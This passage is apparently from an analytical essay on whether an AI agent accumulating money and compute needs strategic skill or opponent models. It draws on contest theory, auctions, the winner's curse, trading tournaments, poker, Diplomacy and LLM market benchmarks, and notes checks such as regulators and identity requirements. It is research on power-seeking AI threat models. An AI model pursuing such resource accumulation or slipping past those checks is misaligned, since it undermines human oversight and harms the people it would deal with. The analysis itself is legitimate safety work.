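Chess players use fixed rules of this kind. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, observed that a player who cannot foresee an opponent's later moves can still control the centre of the board, which helps against many of those moves. They called this "goal robust power", being in a position to achieve a goal even if circumstances change. But they argued that the value of a position depends on the player's ability, and that seeking this kind of power requires judging how plans might go wrong and working backwards from a goal. If they are right, keeping useful options open takes more foresight than the accumulation account assumes, at least for an agent that has to work out the rules for itself.

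### Measures of one agent's power over another

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents, whose actions together determine what happens next. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) uses a measure of power in these games that it credits to Li and Dennis. One agent's power over another is how far the second agent's expected reward would fall, from its level under everyone's current policies, if the first acted against it for a set number of steps.

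In the three-outcome example with uniform values, an agent that moves right before learning the values can expect 2/3 if the rival stays out and 1/3 if the rival closes the better option. The difference, 1/3, is the rival's power over the agent. If the agent moves left, that power is zero. An agent that subtracts a fraction of the rival's power from its expected gain will move left if the fraction is more than half.

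Training agents to limit the power that others have over them is called power regularization. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium for such agents, a set of policies in which each is the best reply to the others. The usual proof, by John Nash, does not apply because the payoffs depend on the policies themselves. The new proof constructs a second game in which adversaries randomly take control of an agent's partners and try to minimise that agent's reward. The equilibria of this game correspond to those of the original.

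This guarantees that suitable policies exist, but not that agents of limited skill will find them. Li and Dennis's measure reflects skill indirectly, since it starts from the policies that agents actually follow, and a poor policy may leave an agent more exposed. However, a single figure for exposure does not separate the effect of a poor policy from that of a weak position.

*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) calculates one player's "potential power" over another from the equilibria of a game. In its "Lutheran Game", God chooses between two options and is indifferent between them, while Man has no choice. God has total potential power over Man, who has none over God. In another game, two peasants have power over each other, but their landowner has none over either, regardless of strategic skill, because the landowner makes no move in this simplified version.

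## What contest theory says about modelling an opponent

Contest theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies rivals who spend money or effort to win something they cannot all have. How much it helps to model an opponent depends on the kind of contest. In some contests, a fixed rule does well against any opponent, which supports premise 4 of the accumulation argument, that gathering resources takes little strategic skill.

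### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose a burglar can break into one of two houses, one containing $300 and the other $100, and a guard can watch only one. The burglar gets nothing if he picks the house the guard is watching. If he always picks the $300 house, a guard who expects this will stop him every time. If he chooses at random, with a one-in-four chance of picking the $300 house, he gets $75 on average whichever house the guard watches, since a quarter of $300 and three-quarters of $100 are both $75.

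He cannot guarantee more, because the guard can hold him to $75 by watching the $300 house three-quarters of the time. This figure is the value of the game. The two strategies are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011) gives his minimax theorem as

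v* = max over σ1 of [min over σ2 of u1(σ1, σ2)] = min over σ2 of [max over σ1 of u1(σ1, σ2)].

Here σ1 and σ2 are the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and u1 is player 1's average payoff. The middle expression is the most player 1 can guarantee against the worst reply. The last is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. Because the two are equal, an equilibrium strategy earns at least v* on average against anyone.

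An agent can work out such a strategy from the rules alone, without any information about the rival. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, describes an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The table for a real game may be enormous, so the agent may still need a great deal of computation. The best two-player poker programs rely on strategies computed without information about the rival.

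An opponent model can still increase a player's winnings. If the burglar learned that the guard chose a house by tossing a coin, he could go to the $300 house every time and average $150. He would then be predictable, and a guard who noticed could reduce his takings to zero. People often play complex games so far from equilibrium that, according to *Securing Equal Share* (2024), AI agents with equilibrium strategies often beat them without studying their weaknesses. But equilibrium play guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be negative for a player in a weak position. In that case, even perfect equilibrium play only limits the loss.

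### More players, or partly shared interests

Suppose two companies earn nothing unless they adopt the same technical standard. Under standard A the first company earns $2 million and the second $1 million, and under standard B these amounts are reversed. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. If the first company chooses A, it earns $2 million if the second also chooses A and nothing otherwise. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) uses such a game, the "Battle of the Sexes", to show that equilibrium strategies carry no guarantee once interests overlap.

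The first company can guarantee itself at most about $0.67 million on average, by choosing A a third of the time and B otherwise. This safe strategy is not part of any equilibrium of the game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes such gaps between safe and equilibrium strategies outside two-player zero-sum games. If the company knew that its rival was stubborn, it could earn more, $1 million, by giving way, so a model of the particular rival is worth having here.

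Three-player games have the same problem even when they are zero-sum. The standards game becomes one if we add a third player who does nothing and loses whatever the two companies gain. Extra players can also act together. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three choose at random, nobody gains by changing alone, and everyone breaks even on average. If two agree to always choose heads and the third keeps choosing at random, the third loses $1 a round on average. A player who noticed the pattern would choose heads too and lose nothing.

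Most contests over money and compute, including ordinary sales, have several participants or partly shared interests. No general guarantee covers these contests, so each kind needs its own analysis.

### Contests of effort

The economist Gordon Tullock gave his name to a simple model of competition by effort. Two players put in efforts x1 and x2 for a prize worth V, and player 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2), as if each unit of effort were a lottery ticket. Both pay for their effort whether they win or lose. If a unit costs player 1 an amount c1, its average payoff is

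V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c1 × x1.

Competing advertisers face roughly this problem. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a more general version that allows many players, each of whom may value the prize differently.

Player 1 should add effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. The same is true of player 2, with unit cost c2. Setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives

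V × x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1 and V × x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2.

Adding the two equations shows that total effort is V/(c1 + c2). Putting this back into each equation gives

x1 = V × c2/(c1 + c2)² and x2 = V × c1/(c1 + c2)².

Player 1 then wins with probability c2/(c1 + c2) and has an expected net payoff of V × c2²/(c1 + c2)². *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for any number of players and states that this equilibrium is unique.

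With a prize of V = 100 and unit costs of 1, each player puts in 25 units of effort, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If player 1's unit cost falls to 0.1, player 1 puts in about 82.6 units and player 2 about 8.3. Player 1 then wins 91% of the time and nets about 82.6 on average after effort costs of 8.3, while player 2 nets 0.8.

These efforts come with no minimax guarantee, because the game is not zero-sum. Only a player who stays out is sure not to lose money. At equal costs, a player who puts in 25 against a reckless rival who puts in 100 loses 5 on average. The rival loses 20, but that does not reduce the player's own loss.

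### How a cost advantage replaces an opponent model

Suppose player 1 ignores all this and always puts in 100. The table compares the results when player 2 has a unit cost of 1 and puts in its equilibrium effort.

| Player 1's unit cost | Player 2's effort | Player 1 nets with equilibrium effort | Player 1 nets with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 31.8 |
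| 0.1 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 82.4 |

When costs are equal, a contestant who follows the rule wins 80% of the time but pays 100 for an average prize of 80. A 20% cost advantage is enough to break even. With a tenfold cost advantage, the contestant wins 92% of the time and pays 10, so the rule earns almost as much as the calculated effort would.

Knowing the rival helps a player avoid wasting effort, but waste matters less when the player's cost of effort is low. If the players' costs are equal and player 1 doubles its equilibrium effort, its net gain falls by a third, from 25 to 16.7. If player 1 has the tenfold cost advantage, doubling its effort reduces the gain by only 5%, from 82.6 to 78.7. Any effort between 50 and 150 would net it about 80 or more, so the low-cost player needs little care in choosing a rule for setting its effort.

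It is also hard for a rival to make the low-cost player lose money. If the low-cost player always puts in 100, that happens only when the rival puts in more than 900, nine times what the prize is worth. A rival who knows this rule in advance does best by putting in nothing, because each unit of effort would cost 1 and bring in less than 1. The low-cost player then nets 90, more than in equilibrium. A player without the cost advantage who announced the same rule would also drive the rival out, but would only break even.

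Even players with equal costs can do well without a detailed model of each other if they choose the right rule. If player 1 always puts in 25, it nets 61.2 against a lazy rival who puts in 4, and perfect knowledge of the rival would raise this only to 64. Against an aggressive rival who puts in 64, player 1 nets 3.1 instead of a possible 4. In these cases, player 1 gains far more from analysing the contest correctly than from knowing its rival.

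A player with a large cost advantage can also net a lot against many rivals. Ten players with unit costs of 1 would each put in 9 and net only 1. If one of them had a unit cost of 0.1 instead, that player would net about 81.

The advantage disappears if rivals can copy it. If both players have a unit cost of 0.1, each puts in 250 and nets 25, the same net gain as when both costs were 1. Whoever sets the rules may also reduce the advantage. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players with unequal costs who compete on several fronts at once. If the organiser wants to maximise total effort and may treat the players differently, the best rule can include a head start for the weaker one. An accumulator that keeps winning on cost should therefore expect platforms or regulators to change the terms.

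In other contests, the highest effort always wins. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts these "all-pay auctions" with Tullock's lottery. When costs are equal, a player who always puts in 60 loses to one who puts in 61, so players have to be unpredictable. But a player with a tenfold cost advantage can put in slightly more than 100, which a sensible rival would not match, and net about 90.

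### Auctions where bidders know what the prize is worth to them

An auction's payment rule can remove the need to model opponents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that amount, whatever the other bidders do. Bidding more changes the result only when it wins the item at a price above its worth, and bidding less changes it only when the bidder loses a profitable purchase.

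In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so bidding the full value leaves no profit. How far below it to bid depends on the competition. If the bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, then in equilibrium each of n bidders bids (n − 1)/n of their own value. A bidder who values the item at $30 bids $20 against two rivals and $27 against nine. To choose a bid, it is enough to know the number of rivals and the range of their values, as long as the others bid in a similar way.

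Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared these theoretical bids with bids by language models and by people, reconstructing the human figures from summaries of earlier experiments. People's bids differed from the theory by about 6% on average in second-price auctions and 25% in first-price ones. Bids by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from August 2025, differed by 0.2% or less in both. The model could calculate the theoretical bids from the rules, without feedback from earlier auctions.

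### Buying from an owner who knows more

A buyer who misunderstands why the seller is selling can lose money even with low costs and good arithmetic. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied this problem in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, using the purchase of a company. In the usual version, the company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. The buyer makes one bid, and the owner accepts it if it is at least what the company is worth to the owner.

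A bid of 60 loses the buyer 9 on average. The owner accepts it only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner, which happens 60% of the time. The companies the buyer gets are therefore worth 30 to their owners on average and 45 to the buyer, a loss of 15 per purchase. A buyer who overlooks this would expect to gain 15, because the company is worth 50 to the owner on average and so 75 to the buyer.

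The same happens with any bid b up to 100. The owner accepts with probability b/100, and the company is then worth b/2 to the owner on average and 0.75b to the buyer. The average result is

(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400.

Every positive bid therefore loses money on average. A bid above 100 loses even more, because the buyer always gets the company but pays more than 100 for something worth 75 on average. The best bid is zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

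Low bidding costs do not help here. An agent that makes 1,000 such bids of 60 in a day at no expense will lose about 9,000. It would profit only if it could use the companies well enough to make them worth more than twice as much to it as to their owners, and a factor of 1.5 is not enough. If the factor were 2.5, a bid of 100 would gain 25 on average.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. An offer to buy attracts mainly the people with the most reason to accept it, who tend to be those with the worst goods. If an agent offers $600 for any used graphics card of a certain model, owners of worn-out cards will be the keenest to sell. In financial markets, a standing offer to buy shares may attract traders who know that the price is about to fall. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, mention a model by Kevin Rock that uses adverse selection to explain why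 companies sell their shares cheaply when they first go public. In his model, better-informed investors buy more of the good issues, so other investors need a discount to make up for the bad ones they are left with.

The fixed rule "never bid" protects the buyer without any model of the particular owner, but it gains no resources. A seller's willingness to sell suggests that the item is worth less than the buyer thought, so an agent needs better information or different terms, such as an inspection or a warranty, to buy profitably. *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a shopper who buys a rug for much less than expected. Most people in that position feel uneasy because the seller accepted the price.

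### The winner's curse in auctions

When several people bid for the same thing without knowing its value, the winner can lose money by overestimating it, which is called the winner's curse. Suppose an oil field is worth the same to every company, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million too low to $10 million too high. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is usually too high. With n independent estimates, the highest is too high by an average of 10 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) million dollars, which is $6 million with four companies and $8 million with nine. If each of four companies bids its estimate and the winner pays its bid, the winner loses $6 million on average.

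The correction depends on the number of bidders and the size of their errors, so an agent can calculate it without knowing anything about the individual companies. Sometimes the correction is to bid more. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a second-price auction in which two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum. A naive bidder adds 2.5, the average of the unseen number, to the one they see. In equilibrium, each bids twice the number they see, because a small change in a bid matters only when the rival's bid is almost the same, and such a rival has probably seen almost the same number. Someone who sees 2 should bid 4 instead of 4.5, but someone who sees 3.5 should bid 7 instead of 6.

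### How often people fall for it

In an early experiment, bidders competed for jars of objects, each jar worth $8.00. Thaler (1988) reported that their estimates of the value averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, found that this overpayment, known as the winner's curse, grows with uncertainty about the value and with the number of bidders.

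Most people also bid too much for the company. Charness and Levin reported that bids in earlier studies were typically between 50 and 75. They removed the owner to find out whether people overbid because they failed to think about the owner. Participants chose a bid and then one of 100 face-down cards numbered 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card's number, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times that number.

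The best bid is again zero, but only 8% of bids were zero among people who started with this task and had brief instructions. The rate was 40% among people who had more detailed instructions and had first practised on an easier version. In that version, every card was worth either 0 or 99, and 30% to 59% of bids were zero. Bidding 99 there gives an equal chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. When the experimenters offered other people the equivalent gambles directly, 39 out of 46 chose the one equivalent to bidding zero.

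Charness and Levin concluded that people fail to ask what a future event, such as winning the auction, would tell them. Their participants made the usual mistake even without an opponent, so failing to model an opponent cannot be the whole cause. It may still contribute in auctions with real rivals. Koch and Penczynski argued that models of these auctions must include both mistaken beliefs about other bidders and a failure to reason about what winning implies.

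Experience helps, though apparently not in every setting. Participants improved little over 30 rounds of the card task. Charness and Levin also cited research by Glenn Harrison and John List in which experienced bidders mostly avoided the winner's curse in familiar roles but often fell for it in unfamiliar ones. An accumulator that moves from one market to another would repeatedly face unfamiliar roles.

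The language models in Shah and colleagues' experiments made the same mistake. GPT-4o bidders competed in first-price auctions for a prize that was worth the same to every bidder, though none knew how much. Winners lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, and no winner in the seven-bidder auctions made a profit. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew the prize's value but made substantial errors when it didn't. Both models are at least a year old, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems. But GPT-5-mini's results show that near-perfect bidding in one kind of auction need not carry over to another.

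Large companies have made the mistake too. In 1971, three petroleum engineers blamed the winner's curse for their industry's poor returns on offshore oil leases. A later study, which Charness and Levin summarise, found that the companies made money on average, but that most would have made more by cutting all their bids by a constant factor. That simple rule would have made up for some of the skill they lacked. Many of the companies earned hundreds of millions of dollars less than the best possible profit.

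### What each contest demands

In the table, "rival" includes a seller on the other side of a deal.

| Contest | Good policy without a model of the particular rival? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game | Yes, an equilibrium strategy | The rules and enough computation |
| More players, or partly shared interests | No general guarantee | Often, a forecast of what the others will do |
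| Tullock contest, equal costs | Usually, if the effort is about right | The prize's value and a rough idea of the rival's cost |
| Tullock contest, tenfold cost advantage | Yes, almost any large effort | An advantage that rivals cannot copy |
| All-pay auction, equal costs | Only an unpredictable one | Random choice and a limit on spending |
| Second-price auction, known own value | Yes, bid that value | Nothing about the rivals |
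| First-price auction, known own value | Usually, bid a set fraction of it | The number of rivals and the range of their values |
| Auction for a prize of uncertain common value | Partly, correct the bid for what winning implies | The number of bidders and the size of their errors |
| Purchase from a better-informed owner | Only staying out, in the company problem | Inspection, a warranty or a much better use for the goods |

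## Simple rules and strategists in trading tournaments and games

Most of the auctions discussed so far had several buyers bidding for one prize. Stock exchanges mostly use a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and anyone may accept an offer from the other side. The best strategy for such a market is hard to calculate, so researchers have studied it by having programs trade. They have also had programs play against people in poker and in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. In many of these contests, a simple or fixed policy competed against rivals that predicted, learned or planned.

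### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that quoted random prices. One version could quote any price. The other also quoted at random, but buyers could not bid more than the item was worth to them, and sellers could not ask for less than their cost.

The experiment measured efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If an item is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4, a trade between them creates a gain of $6. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), a survey, gives the average efficiency in five markets with different supply and demand:

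| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no constraint | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, never at a loss | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

The constrained programs did about as well as people, although they had no memory and made no forecasts. Buyers who value the item highly tend to bid high and therefore trade early. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows towards the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many items as sellers offer. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction.

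But a trader can still do badly in an efficient market. In the example, the total gain is $6 whether the buyer gains $5 by paying $5 or gains 50 cents by paying $9.50. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) points out that Gode and Sunder also compared each trader's profit with what it would have earned at the equilibrium price, and that random traders' profits differed more from this benchmark than people's did. An agent accumulating resources needs profits of its own, so the efficiency figures are only weak evidence that gathering resources takes little skill.

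Even the market result has limits. According to the survey, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that the average price of random trades comes close to equilibrium only if the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. They wrote a program called ZIP, which raises or lowers its profit margin in response to recent offers and trades. In some cases, ZIP traders' profits were only about a tenth as far from equilibrium levels as random traders' profits. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the original experiment and found that its results depended on an overlooked assumption that every trade cancelled all standing offers, so everyone then drew new random prices.

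The rule against trading at a loss also requires traders to know what the item is worth to them. The buyer of the company in the previous section did not know this, and no exchange could have enforced the rule for the buyer.

### The Santa Fe tournament

In 1990, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, ran a tournament for programs that traded in a double auction. The organisers' guide, Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), offered $10,000 in prizes, which the institute would divide in proportion to trading profits. Researchers and people from industry entered 30 programs. Each trading period alternated between a step in which all traders could post bids and asking prices and a step in which the highest bidder and the lowest-priced seller could accept each other's offer.

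The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, waited while the others haggled. When the highest bid and the lowest asking price were close enough, it would "jump in and steal the deal", as the organisers put it. If the highest bid is $6.90 and the lowest asking price is $7.00, a waiting buyer who values the item at $9 can offer $7.00 and gain $2, having revealed nothing during the haggling. The second-place program worked in much the same way.

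Rust, Miller and Palmer reported in *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies* that Kaplan's rule of thumb earned significantly more than programs that predicted prices statistically, calculated optimal offers or learned from experience. Chen and Tai noted in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that the winner was simple, did not adapt and made no predictions, but that other entries with the same characteristics did badly, so simplicity was not enough. Kaplan's rule worked because it could rely on the other programs to reveal a good price.

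Here too, the market's success was separate from any one trader's success. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) reported that trading typically brought prices to equilibrium and achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains. The survey puts efficiency at around 97% after the organisers removed the last-placed programs. Kaplan's program contributed little to finding the price. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls the program's strategy a parasite because it relied on other traders to find the price.

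In a further experiment, the organisers let the more profitable programs become more numerous. Kaplan's program, which relied on other traders to post prices, earned the most when the mixture was roughly even, so it spread. Once its copies were in the majority, the market became inefficient because too few traders were posting prices for the others to act on. If every trader waits for someone else to make an offer, no trades take place. The population then went through a cycle of ups and downs.

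This is a problem for a system that accumulates resources by running many copies of itself. If the program depends on other traders' prices, its copies would compete for the same trading opportunities and could eventually drive out the behaviour they depend on.

### Later contests with different rivals

In later tests by Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das, two adaptive programs, ZIP and GD, did better than Kaplan's. In a related experiment, modified versions of GD and ZIP earned about 20% more than human traders, though the people improved as they got used to the software. GD uses recent offers and trades to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. It does not need data on who made which offer, so it gains from information about the market without a model of any particular rival.

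Chen and Tai used the Santa Fe rules to compare 11 strategies in 1,000 randomly drawn groups of four buyers and four sellers. GD earned the most on average. Adaptive strategies generally earned more than fixed ones, but their profits varied more. Traders who quoted what the item was worth to them earned less, but very consistently.

They then added a trader that bred new rules from its most profitable old ones. This trader overtook GD with a stock of 50 rules, and also with only five, which by then had shrunk to almost the simplest possible form. Constant selection among simple rules therefore beat a strategy that an economist had carefully designed. But the trader needed from hundreds to more than a thousand trading days to learn, and few businesses could experiment for that long.

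No ranking of these programs has held up against every mix of rivals. For years, researchers considered a program called Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) the best published trading strategy. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, ran over a million simulated market sessions and found that GDX, a 2002 extension of GD, routinely did better. In an earlier study of more than 3.4 million sessions, Cliff found that AA also lost overall to Shaver, a rule that offers one cent more than the best bid, or one cent less than the best asking price, whenever it can do so without a loss. The original tests of AA used fewer than 30,000 sessions and covered too few combinations of rivals to reveal these losses.

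Waiting was also a good strategy in the 2000 Trading Agent Competition, in which programs acted as travel agents and bought flights, hotel rooms and tickets. Most designers discovered that their programs should put off all serious bidding until the end.

Strategy mattered more in the 2003 supply-chain version of the competition. Each program ran a computer manufacturer and had to decide how many components to order at the start. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues explain in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* that early evidence suggested aggressive buying would make everyone unprofitable. They gave their own program, Deep Maize, a pre-emptive strategy meant to neutralise this buying. To design it, they had to foresee how the other entrants' policies would combine, so Deep Maize did not have to work this out during the game. A market for scarce components resembles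 the market for compute more than a double auction for single items does, so this case counts against relying on the simplest rules.

### Reasoning about another's reasoning

A player can model an opponent at several levels. Suppose Anne and Ben are playing rock-paper-scissors, and Anne has just played rock. At level zero, Ben expects rock again and plays paper. At level one, Anne predicts this and plays scissors. At level two, Ben predicts her scissors and plays rock. At level three, Anne predicts his rock and plays paper.

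Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2013) simulated players who reasoned at different levels in four competitive games. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports that level-two players earned more than level-one players, who earned more than level-zero players. Later simulations gave the same ranking in repeated games where the players' interests partly overlapped. In the four competitive games, a third level added much less than the first two. If this holds more widely, an accumulator might get most of the benefit of opponent modelling from quite shallow reasoning.

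A player who reasons more deeply can also do worse by overestimating the opponent. If Ben is still reasoning at level zero and plays paper, Anne's level-three choice of paper only ties, whereas her level-one choice of scissors would have won. She could instead choose at random and rely on the minimax guarantee, but then she would gain nothing from Ben's predictability.

In another of de Weerd's experiments, people played a repeated negotiation game without knowing that their opponent was a program. People do not usually start with level-two reasoning, but they used it far more often when the program did too. An accumulator's early successes against careless counterparties may therefore overstate how well it would do once they have a reason to think harder.

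*HARBOR* (2025) tested similar reasoning in auctions between language models. One bidder received or inferred information about what its rivals wanted. To earn more, it needed accurate profiles of them and a strategy for using those profiles. Part of the advantage of modelling rivals comes from their not doing the same. When every bidder modelled the others, bidding became more aggressive, and the bidder that reasoned at the second level did not always earn more.

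### Poker without models of individual players

Six-player poker is a hard test for a fixed policy, because equilibrium strategies carry no guarantee with more than two players. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that nevertheless beat leading professionals at the game. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Luck makes such results uncertain, and the standard error was about half that amount.

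Brown and Sandholm produced Pluribus's basic strategy by having copies of the program play one another, starting from random moves. After each hand, the program compared its choices with the alternatives and shifted towards those that would have done better. Training took eight days on a 64-core server. During a game, Pluribus searched a few moves ahead, allowing for each player to continue with the basic strategy or with a version that folded, called or raised more often. It did not adapt to the habits of individual opponents.

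To keep its bets from revealing its cards, Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding. This is considerable strategic skill. Pluribus therefore shows that computation can replace a model of particular opponents, but not that a player can win without looking ahead or concealing information.

### Why Diplomacy was different

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to an ally, and players don't have to keep their promises. Even in the version without messages, players have to work out who will support whom.

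Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, as Pluribus had been. DORA reached superhuman performance in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player version, its strategy was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Researchers at Meta later reported that a program of this kind did poorly among several human players because its moves did not fit what potential allies expected.

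The number of players alone cannot explain the difference between Diplomacy and poker, since Pluribus faced five opponents in poker. Poker forbids players to cooperate, and most usually fold early in a hand, often leaving only two. In Diplomacy, a player who cannot find allies loses. The problem is similar to that of the two companies choosing a technical standard. Copies of a program can settle on conventions that work well among themselves, then play with people who use different ones.

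Meta's Cicero program (2022) dealt with this by learning to predict human moves from records of past games and the current conversation. It planned moves that would do well if everyone played roughly as humans do, and a language model then wrote messages to match its plans. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

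A related program, Diplodocus, showed that conversation was not essential. In a 200-game tournament without messages, two versions of it had higher average scores than any human participant who had played more than two games. Diplodocus also combined self-play with a model of human play. The self-play programs had lacked a model of how people in general behave, which a program can learn from records before it plays any particular rival.

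### Language models in games and markets

Language models learn from human writing, so they may already have some of the knowledge of human behaviour that Cicero's designers had to supply. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones still played adequately. This suggests that strategic ability in such games comes at least partly with general ability and does not always need a specialised program.

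*DipLLM* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In each game, the model controlled one power against six copies of a rival program, chosen from a group that included Cicero. Its average score was 23.0%, while an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It won 22.3% of its games outright and was eliminated in 27.4%. None of the programs in this comparison used the move search that Cicero normally runs during play, so the score does not show how the model would do against Cicero at full strength.

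Both studies are more than a year old, and newer models are likely to do better. Neither repeated Cicero's test of joining a league of people who did not know they were playing against a program. Language models can now play Diplomacy competently against other programs, but these results do not show how well they keep the trust of human allies.

Knowledge gained before trading starts seems to account for much of the advantage in simulated markets. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a market where households trade electricity with one another. It compared language models with random bidders and with a simple learning program that tried different prices and favoured those that had paid off. The language models looked at past auction results and produced more trades and larger total gains in the early stages, while the learning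 program needed the equivalent of about 40 days to find good prices. However, sellers took a growing share of the gains at the buyers' expense.

*BLAST* (2026) set language models against fixed formulas in a simulated market for radio frequencies. The models made 84 transactions in first-price auctions and 54 in second-price auctions, while the formulas made 25 and 22. Trading more often is not evidence of greater skill here, because some of the models' transactions did not lead to a sale, for example when the bid was too low, and the gains in efficiency were mixed.

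*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had four copies each of six language models compete in one market over 30 trading periods. Most of the models traded near the asset's underlying value, and their final holdings differed only moderately. When all traders price an asset sensibly, a better strategist has few mistakes to exploit.

### From games to open markets

Several features of these contests make fixed rules look better than they would in business. Pluribus could practise against itself because the rules of poker define every legal move, but nobody has a complete list of what a cloud provider might do to a suspicious customer. A program that practised in a simulated market would face a lawsuit or a frozen account only if its designers had thought to include one.

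Every hand in the Pluribus experiment also began with the same number of chips, so a bad hand could not bankrupt the program, and it could not carry winnings into the next one. A company, by contrast, can use its profits to grow, and one large loss may put it out of business.

The poker professionals had agreed to keep playing, and the traders in the Santa Fe tournament could not refuse to deal with Kaplan's program. Outside a tournament, people who keep losing to the same trader can take their business elsewhere, and online poker sites ban programs. Diplomacy is better evidence about the risk of losing cooperation, since its players can refuse to help someone they distrust and can join forces against a leader. But Cicero played anonymously, while an accumulator would usually have to prove its identity to open a bank account.

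None of the contests had a regulator that could intervene after seeing who was winning. An exchange could make Kaplan's strategy less profitable by extending trading whenever a late offer arrived, and a financial authority could suspend the trader.

Tournaments are also harder than ordinary business in other ways. The entrants designed their programs to beat one another, and Pluribus faced some of the world's best players. An accumulator can look for less attentive opponents, and both sides can gain from many of its deals. Simple rules should therefore carry over best to small purchases of standard goods on an anonymous exchange that enforces payment and delivery. A large buyer loses much of this protection because its orders move the price even if it is anonymous, and other traders can profit by buying ahead of it.

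## Simulated companies: fixed rules, language models and rivals

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated companies, which can go bankrupt and often have to spend money long before they earn any back. In two of these simulations, researchers also used a fixed rule to run a company.

### A software company with an automatic competitor

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 language models each run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and computing capacity, and can negotiate with corporate customers. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

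Customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and tastes. Each customer requires a certain quality at each price, and subscribes if the product seems to meet it. The model is not shown these requirements, so it has to infer them from sales records, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. The company pays its costs immediately, but subscribers pay monthly, and a mistake may not drive them away until weeks later.

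Each model ran the company three times. Only three models ever finished with more than the original $1 million, and none matched the fixed rule.

| Manager | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
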